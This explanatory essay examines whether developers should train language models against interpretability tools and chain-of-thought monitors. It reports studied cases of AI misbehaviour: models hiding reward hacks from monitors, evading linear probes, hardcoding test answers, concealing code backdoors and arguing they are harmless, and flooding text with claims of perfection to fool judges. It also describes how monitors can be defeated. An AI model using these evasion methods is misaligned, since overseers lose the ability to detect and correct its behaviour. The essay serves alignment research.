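Adding tools catches more bad cases but can also raise more false alarms. Suppose three tools each miss 10% of bad cases and wrongly flag 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The developer can raise the alarm when any one tool flags a case, or only when at least two do. The table applies both rules to the service with 1,000,000 interactions.

| | One tool | Any of three | Two of three |
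|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases missed | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 29,700 | about 300 |
| Time to read the false alarms | 833 hours | 2,475 hours | 25 hours |

Requiring two of the three tools to agree improves on a single tool in both respects. But if the three tools always make the same mistakes, every column is the same as the first.

Real tools fall in between. Images that fooled one kind of attribution map usually failed to fool the others, and the ten toxicity probes trained by Wehner and Fritz pointed in quite different directions. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that monitors of written reasoning are more alike than probes, because they all miss a plan that the model stops writing down. It also describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade probes that score each token separately. Probes that took the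 maximum over tokens, or used attention to combine them, still worked. Mixing designs may therefore help more than adding more probes of the same design, and it takes little extra compute because all the probes can read the same activations.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

A developer who wants to use a probe in training can at least stop representation drift from affecting the reward. To do this, the model being trained generates the text, a frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations.

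In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. All seven work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method's success because it offers a platform for training models with interpretability tools.

The model studied, Gemma-3-12B-IT, wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check nearly 5 million claims from these answers and found 23% of them unsupported. Two monitoring probes were trained on the resulting labels. One finds the words that make up a checkable claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.

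If that probability reaches 0.7, the model sees its claim again in a separate conversation and has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two reward probes then grade the response, one for corrections and one for retractions. For example, the model wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business, but the Commission blocked the deal in 2019. The model then wrote that it knew of no such decision in 2005, and Gemini judged this a correct retraction.

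During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Two identical corrections therefore earn the same probe score even if the trained model's activations differ, so training doesn't reward a shift in activations that would fool the probe. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the gradient doesn't pass through the probe whichever model it reads, although Goodfire's article *Features as Rewards* attributes this to the frozen copy.

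The model can still learn wording that the probes misjudge. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, where the reward favoured harmful text that a probe missed, about 30% of the evasion remained when the original and the trained model processed identical text. A frozen copy would have removed only that part. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit evasive wording by having the original Gemma judge whether each response was readable and specific. They also wanted probes too simple to learn strange rules, although the one that finds claims is a small four-layer transformer.

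### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the trained model is 58% less likely to hallucinate when it runs with the probes. The averages from their three runs show where the reduction comes from.

| | False claims per answer | Share of the original removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections inserted while it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
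| After counting the claims that the corrections repair | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part of the improvement comes from inserting corrections into the answer. The model then avoids building on the error and seems to become more careful overall. In the last step, the corrections fix about 3.1 false claims per answer but spoil 0.9 true ones. These figures also depend on extra computation after training, because the model writes 32 versions of each response and the reward probes help choose the best.

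Without any training on a probe, the same monitor and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31%, more than half of the full reduction. A developer who wanted to keep every probe out of training could use just the monitor and corrections.

The saving is also smaller once the cost of training the reward probes is included. For 300 training steps, grading every response with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, while the probes used $3,818 of computing, about a ninetieth as much. But Gemini first had to grade about 659,000 corrections and retractions to train the probes, which comes to about $23,000 at the same price per search. The saving on the first run is therefore closer to 13-fold, and it approaches 90-fold only if the developer reuses the probes many times.

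### Did the probes survive?

Prasad and colleagues tested the probes on the trained model's own activations. Before training, the monitor caught 62% of false claims. Afterwards it caught 61%, or 56% when the answers included inserted corrections. Between 85% and 88% of its flags on the trained model were correct. About 55% of the responses the reward probes helped choose successfully corrected or retracted a false claim, whether the probes read the original model or the trained one.

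This is good evidence that one round of training can leave both sets of probes usable as alarms, but weaker evidence about harder cases. The monitoring probes never scored the responses for the reward, so they were closer to held-out tools than to targets. The model also always had an honest way to earn the reward, because it could retract a fact it didn't know. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests this explains why evasion was less of a problem here than in Gupta and Jenner's experiment. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result.

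The evaluation is also vulnerable to shared errors, because Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and later judged the trained model's answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of vague correction, the probes learn to reward it, the model learns to write it, and Gemini counts it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which should have exposed common mistakes but could easily have missed rare ones.

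Training also made the alarm's mistakes more harmful. When the monitor flagged a true claim, the original Gemma stood by the claim about 37% of the time. The trained model almost never did, since maintaining a claim earned no reward. The inserted corrections derailed about 3% of answers. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model said it knew of no such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

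The corrections can also mislead readers about the model. They were written after a probe flagged a claim and software prompted the model to respond, but many begin with "actually, let me check that", which wrongly suggests that the model noticed the error itself.

### One direction with several jobs

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, uses a single direction for monitoring a trait such as sycophancy, for finding training data that would strengthen it, and for training the model. This direction, called a persona vector, is the difference between the model's average activations when it displays the trait and when it does not.

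They also added the vector to the model's activations while training it on data that encouraged the trait. The vector already pushes the activations toward the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When they removed the vector after training, the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

The vectors tracked traits in the original models, and movement along them matched changes in behaviour after ordinary training. Neither result shows that a vector is still a good monitor after steering. Steering reduces the pressure to develop the trait along the monitored direction, so any sycophancy that the model still learns may lie in other directions. When Chen and colleagues penalised movement along the vector instead, this limited the trait less well than steering did, and they suggested that the model had represented the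 trait another way. A developer could check for this by extracting a new vector from the steered model and comparing how well the old and new vectors predict its behaviour. The check would take little work because the extraction is automatic and needs only a description of the trait.

### Protecting the part that the tool reads

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposes a more fundamental separation, in which a tool could read one part of a system and influence the reward, as long as the reward did not directly update that part.

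The idea comes from the human brain. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if they cannot see it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, so it does something like reading a probe. Yet people do not normally relieve this distress by ceasing to believe that the friend is suffering. Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors update beliefs, while rewards update desires, which score how good each thought or plan seems. The reward therefore depends on beliefs but cannot change them in ways that would increase it.

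Byrnes corrected this account in February 2026. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving someone, and only one of them triggers the alarm. The reward will not create the undetected plan, but if the system tries it, the reward makes it more likely next time. A plan that only partly avoids detection can also earn some reward and lead the system towards one that avoids it fully. If the system starts by following the undetected plan in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that plan by 1.5, the system will follow it about half the time after 17 rounds.

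A frozen copy has the same strength and weakness, since training cannot change what the probe reads but can select for text that the probe misses. In Byrnes's version, the beliefs would keep updating from experience, whereas a frozen copy contains only what the model had learned by the time the developer made the copy.

Nobody has shown how to build the proposed system from a language model, which does not keep beliefs and desires in separate parts. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a training signal can change, but doubted whether a competitive model would have weights for desires alone. Byrnes presents the proposal as a research direction that might fail. People, too, learn to avoid situations that would trigger their sympathy.

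### Separate tools for explanation and alarm

A simpler option is to raise alarms with a probe and give reviewers something else to read. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* favours training on probes and leaving the written reasoning alone, because people can read the reasoning but could never read activations directly. However, a penalty from a probe also changes the text. The review responds that the evasions seen so far are easy for a reader to spot. Models have justified their cheating as good engineering, submitted a hardcoded solution and admitted it was a hack, or filled the text with noise. This response will be less convincing if models write down less of their reasoning. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* proposes using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, which would limit how much a penalty on answers affects the reasoning.

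A natural-language autoencoder could also provide the explanation. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This training does not use an alarm's labels, so a mislabelled example that distorts the probe need not distort the description. But both tools use the same activations, and neither can recover information that training has erased from them. The descriptions also failed to help agents identify causes in CHIVE, so being independent of the alarm's labels does not by itself make them good explanations.

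The model's behaviour may be the most independent evidence. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internals alone are unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action, although they could help people understand why an action was bad. If a probe raised an alarm about the cabinet agent, a reviewer could then look at the file the agent created and the email it sent, neither of which depends on the probe being right.

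The downside of this arrangement depends on how many unflagged cases reviewers read, because they can catch the alarm's misses only in those cases. In the service with 1,000,000 interactions, the alarm misses 10 bad cases among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers would need 83 hours to read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases, and that sample would have about a 1% chance of including a bad one.

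A developer could measure the overlap with less work by mixing 200 fabricated reports with 200 honest ones, running the alarm on them and having reviewers judge all 400 from the separate explanation. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 33 hours. Suppose the alarm misses 20 of the fabricated reports. If reviewers miss 2 of those 20, the errors look close to independent, but if they miss 15, the second tool is adding little. The estimate covers only the kinds of deception that the developer thought to plant.

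## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

A developer who never trains on an interpretability tool needs no frozen copies and fewer spare probes. Some people think developers should make this a rule, while others think a rule would stop useful research before anyone knows how much damage training on these tools does.

### The case for a ban

The best-known version of the rule comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). A model produces an output X by some method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. Under the rule, developers may train on X but never on M or T, because T is "how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Training on T teaches the model to defeat T, so developers can no longer tell what the model is doing in the cases where they most need to know.

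Suppose 20% of a company's training runs would produce a deceptive model, and a tool flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. If the company keeps the tool out of training and discards every model it flags, 2.7% of the models that pass are deceptive. If the company trains on the tool instead, half of the would-be deceptive models might become honest while the other half learn to pass. This halves the amount of deception, but 10% of the models that pass are then deceptive, and the tool can no longer detect them. Training on the tool saves the company money, since keeping it out of training means discarding 26% of its models.

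Mowshowitz was responding to the OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, in which an agent penalized for suspicious reasoning at first became more capable without hacking more often. With further training, it learned to hide its hacks. Mowshowitz argues that a model can avoid getting caught either by not hacking or by fooling the monitor, and that it learns to fool the monitor later because that is harder. A developer who tested the penalty only briefly could therefore conclude that it was safe.

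The rule is hard to follow completely. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's readings that affects this model or another one as training on the monitor, including repairs to a training task after the monitor reveals a loophole. OpenAI had already raised the possibility that repairing only the loopholes a monitor finds might favour hacks that it misses, but had seen no evidence of this. Under Mowshowitz's definition, even a company that obeys the rule makes the monitor's readings somewhat less useful as evidence whenever it acts on an alarm.

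Commercial incentives also work against the rule. Training on the tool makes a model look better immediately, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people. Users also like to read a model's reasoning, which gives companies a reason to make it presentable. The industry has adopted a milder position than a ban, with the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommending that, all else equal, developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'"

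### Goodfire's plan

The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Thomas McGrath set out a research programme called intentional design in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It aims to use interpretability tools to see what a model would learn from each piece of training data, then choose which of those lessons the model keeps. For example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. A sparse autoencoder can split the training update into labelled components, and the developer could keep the mathematics and drop the slang. McGrath acknowledges that deleting the slang direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns to express the slang another way. Goodfire is therefore looking for methods that do not oppose the training signal from the data.

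*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum post, asks whether this is the forbidden technique under another name. In the classic version of that technique, a developer detects a bad thought and penalises it, whereas Goodfire would choose which parts of an update to apply. The post leaves open whether this difference matters. Choosing parts of the update probably helps only to the extent that the labels cover all of it. If part of the slang sits in a component that nobody has labelled correctly, the model can still learn it there, where the tool is least likely to reveal it.

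The main objection was that alignment researchers need interpretability tools as a held-out test. Critics feared that Goodfire would sell leading companies help with training on those tools. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* could not see where else investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from. Nanda, who wrote the post, thought such a plan would make little business sense. There are only about five such customers, and Nanda did not expect any of them to pay more than about $25 million for work they could reproduce themselves.

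McGrath accepts that training on interpretability tools could compromise them as a test, and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run all the time, so sparse autoencoders would suit training. A company needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once, so it could reserve slower tools for that test, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals. McGrath also concedes that interpretability tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how different they can be. Any such solution would need extensive testing "before being allowed anywhere near a frontier training run", meaning the training of a leading company's most capable models.

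### Nanda's reply

Nanda argues that the ban singles out internals without good reason, because all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers already reward answers that look good to a judge, although models can exploit this. Internals could also help where outputs are uninformative. For example, two agents might both admit that the return label is unreadable, one of them only because it recognises a test. A reward based on their activations might distinguish them even though their reports match.

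A commenter on Nanda's post adds that developers have long trained models on something close to a probe. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer that turns its final activations into a score, and training on that score does not seem to have ruined interpretability. However, those activations usually come from the reward model rather than the model being trained, so this precedent supports probes on a frozen copy better than probes on the model itself.

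Some opponents accept the comparison with ordinary training but draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Bronson Schoen, another commenter on Nanda's post, rejects the comparison. He argues that activations produce the reasoning, which leads to the output. A developer who trains on outputs can therefore still check the reasoning and the activations, but one who trains on activations has nothing earlier to check.

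Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and a developer who trained against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards. Training also tends to find the strategy that is easiest to learn. The probe has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if honest behaviour is rewarded almost as well, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn. Goodfire's hallucination experiment was an example of the second case, since the model could always retract a claim.

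### Refitting the probe during training

Nanda worries about refitting a probe repeatedly, perhaps every 100 steps, while the model trains against it. Training against a frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, and the information can move somewhere a new probe will find it. Repeated refitting pushes toward forms that no probe of that kind can read. Developers have a reason to refit, because it would probably make the training more effective.

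One commenter saw no reason to stop after the first refit. They argued that if the information has moved once and a new linear probe can still read it, it will probably move again but is no more likely to become unreadable. Nanda answered that the pressure accumulates. Even if both are right about a single refit, the number of refits matters. If each refit has an independent 1% chance of losing the signal, the total risk is about 4% after four refits and 98% after 400.

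The evidence is mixed. In Fel and colleagues' tiny network, deleting the readable direction at least once every ten steps hid the feature from linear probes. But *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that newly fitted probes still worked on language models that had been trained with constantly updated ones. Longer runs that vary only the refitting interval would show whether Nanda's worry applies to language models.

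### How superficial is the measured feature?

A middle position between a ban and general permission is that the harm depends on what the tool measures. Training can easily defeat the tool if the model can change the measured feature without changing anything else, but hiding the feature makes the model perform worse if it needs the feature in that form to carry out the behaviour.

The direction that a linear probe reads is superficial in this sense. A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* points out that a network's activations can be rotated without changing any output, if the weights that write and read them are adjusted to match. Suppose a deceptive answer has activations (2, 0), a probe reads them with weights (1, 0), and the next layer reads them with weights (3, 1). The probe computes 2 and the next layer computes 6. A quarter turn changes the activations to (0, 2)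 and the next layer's weights to (−1, 3). The next layer still computes 6, but the unchanged probe now computes 0.

A causal test would not reveal this weakness, because the probe's direction may have caused the deception before the rotation, and the rotated direction causes it just as strongly afterwards. To keep working, a tool has to track the feature when it moves. A written plan is harder to move if the model needs it to finish a long task, but this protection weakens as models learn to reason without writing. Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's argument for language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he allows an exception for tools so thorough that no bad thought could go undetected, but considers such tools unlikely.

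The commenter was defending penalties in the reward, which favour different text but do not directly favour a rotation. The post's author thinks these penalties only delay the problem, because reinforcement learning will eventually find and reinforce whatever the probe misses. Even if only 1 in 10,000 sampled answers were a lie that the probe missed, a run of 102,400 answers, the size Wong and colleagues used, would contain about ten such lies. The author also complains that *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the study that optimists cite most, trained its models too briefly to settle the matter.

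That is a good reason to distrust short experiments, but ten samples do not guarantee that the model will learn a habit. The lies must receive more reward than honest answers to the same prompts, and a strong KL penalty can cancel that advantage. If the model evades the probe only through its wording, a separate tool that reads the text may still catch it.

### Does the damage spread to unused tools?

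*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* would allow training on any proxy, including one based on the model's internals, if developers keep other measures uncorrelated with that proxy for testing. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo takes a similar position, and adds that developers must not train on the reserved test or anything remotely similar to it.

To see how much this condition matters, suppose the company with a 20% rate of deceptive models has two equally good tools with independent errors, and that training on one of them again halves the number of deceptive models.

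| Use of the two tools | Deceptive share of models that pass | Models discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out both | 0.3% | 35% |
| Train on one, and the other still works | 1.2% | 18% |
| Train on one, and the other stops telling the models apart | 10% | 10% |

Training on one tool reduces certainty somewhat but saves many runs, provided the damage does not spread. If the damage spreads completely, the second test is worthless, and the company may not know.

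*Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (Aether Research, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks that it could pass by hardcoding an answer. They penalised it using suspicion scores from either a probe or a language-model judge, and checked how this affected the tools they had not used in training. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so only changes in the trained model's text could affect them.

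To measure whether a tool could still separate hacks from honest answers, they used

d′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest answers) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Training against a probe reduced d′ for all the judges, perhaps by more than it did for the other probe. Training against a weak judge also made the probes worse, but training against a strong judge seemed to make most other tools better. In one run against a weak judge, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, even when the code was honest. A strong judge not used in training still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it began to rate the honest answers as suspicious too. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810.

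So damage can spread even between tools that read different things. The study covers one model and one environment, its error bars are wide, and the researchers say they could not have predicted which tools would be damaged. They also found that a tool left out of training often rated hacks as less suspicious than before but could still distinguish them from honest work. In those cases, a developer could restore much of the alarm's effectiveness by resetting its threshold.

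Earlier results are just as mixed. Judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost much of their accuracy, while Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes kept working. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that written reasoning can become less informative even when developers train only on outputs, a practice Mowshowitz's rule permits.

Banning interpretability tools from training doesn't keep every tool intact either, because activations also drift in training that never uses a probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that the AUROC of general deception probes in the *Atlas* fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 as models learned to hardcode answers, although a new probe fitted to that task still reached 1.00.

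Some researchers hope that a varied set of tools will be hard to fool all at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when a monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when a monitor read the reasoning. Its reasoning gave it no advantage against both monitors together. The essay tentatively favours training on several tools and perhaps keeping others back, although each tool used in training leaves one fewer for testing.

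A larger version of the Aether experiment could change minds on both sides. Researchers would train a capable model against a probe for much longer, then give the slow tools that McGrath wants to reserve to investigators who don't know which models had this training. If the investigators found hidden misbehaviour in these models as often as in others, the held-out test argument would be much weaker. If their tools failed along with the probe, dividing the tools as McGrath proposes would offer little protection.

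### Is the reserved tool worth protecting?

Nanda doubts that interpretability yet provides a test that training could ruin. In February 2026, Nanda knew of no lie detector worth trusting and considered the interpretability results in Anthropic's safety reports experimental. Nanda thought probes for misuse were the only use of model internals that had proved important.

Evidence published since then supports both sides. The probes in *Telling FIBS* detected lies that no reader could have spotted, but asking the models worked about as well overall, and none of the tools tested with CHIVE helped agents identify causes. The case for protecting written reasoning is much stronger, and Nanda agrees that such reasoning is easy to read and clearly useful. But protecting it does not guarantee a good test. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger warning that a sufficiently smart deceptive model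 could leave its deception out of its reasoning without being trained to.

Critics can reply that a weak tool may improve, and that a company cannot recover the tool's evidence once it has trained a model on it. That loss affects the trained model and any later model built from it, but the method remains usable on other models. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* therefore proposes that the company evaluate the version from before the interpretability training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and keep both equally available. The old version's results could not reveal misbehaviour that developed later, so this approach is safest when the interpretability training is short and comes last.

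Blind audits could show how useful activations are for detecting misbehaviour. If examining activations repeatedly revealed planted misbehaviour that checks of outputs, written reasoning and answers to direct questions had missed, Nanda's side would have more reason to reserve them for auditing. The critics would be giving up a training method to protect an unhelpful test if activations added nothing over many audits.

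### Who has to prove what?

Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and calls this an "inverted burden of proof". Schoen's example is training on written reasoning, which Anthropic did at first and OpenAI had to write a paper to argue against.

Nanda thinks this research is easy enough that outsiders would do it even if a company never checked. But Nanda would abandon a method only if critics showed that it causes obfuscation and also that either it doesn't achieve its purpose or the tool it breaks is useful. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to study a method, but risky for deciding whether to use it. Outsiders can test open models but not a company's unpublished training run, and the tools whose usefulness they might have to prove are still immature.

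Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to graders, which also supports Schoen's caution. OpenAI found no clear harm, but it checked only after it had trained the models.

No single experiment can settle who should bear the burden, but how companies behave could change people's minds. Nanda's confidence would seem more justified if a company published results from held-out tools before using such a method, and dropped the method when the results were bad. If a company instead released a model trained on the model's own internals without publishing those results, that would support Schoen's prediction.

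### Research and frontier training

Much of the disagreement concerns what companies should do with their most capable models. Nanda does not know whether training on internals would make those models safer and wants research to find out. McGrath's essay also calls for extensive testing first. A small open model that learns to fool a probe in a laboratory does little harm and provides evidence about the method, whereas a company's strongest model could do the same unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to permit the research but require evidence from developers before they use the method on frontier models.

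The remaining objection is that the research makes the method easier to adopt. Nanda expected the difficulty of changing a company's training software to prevent adoption for now, but one commenter estimated that the change would take a few days. Nanda conceded that adding a probe score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying", since the developer could run finished answers through the model again. The software is therefore a weaker barrier to using a probe score in the reward than to training with gradients through a probe.

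Whether to keep interpretability tools out of training also depends on what the training is for. Nanda expects that using a model's internals to improve its coding style would damage audits much less than using them to make it safe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more open to training away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, and says a company should probably not deploy a model it has caught scheming. A company that followed both could use one probe to reward tidy code and keep its deception probes for the audit, provided it checked that the deception probes still worked.
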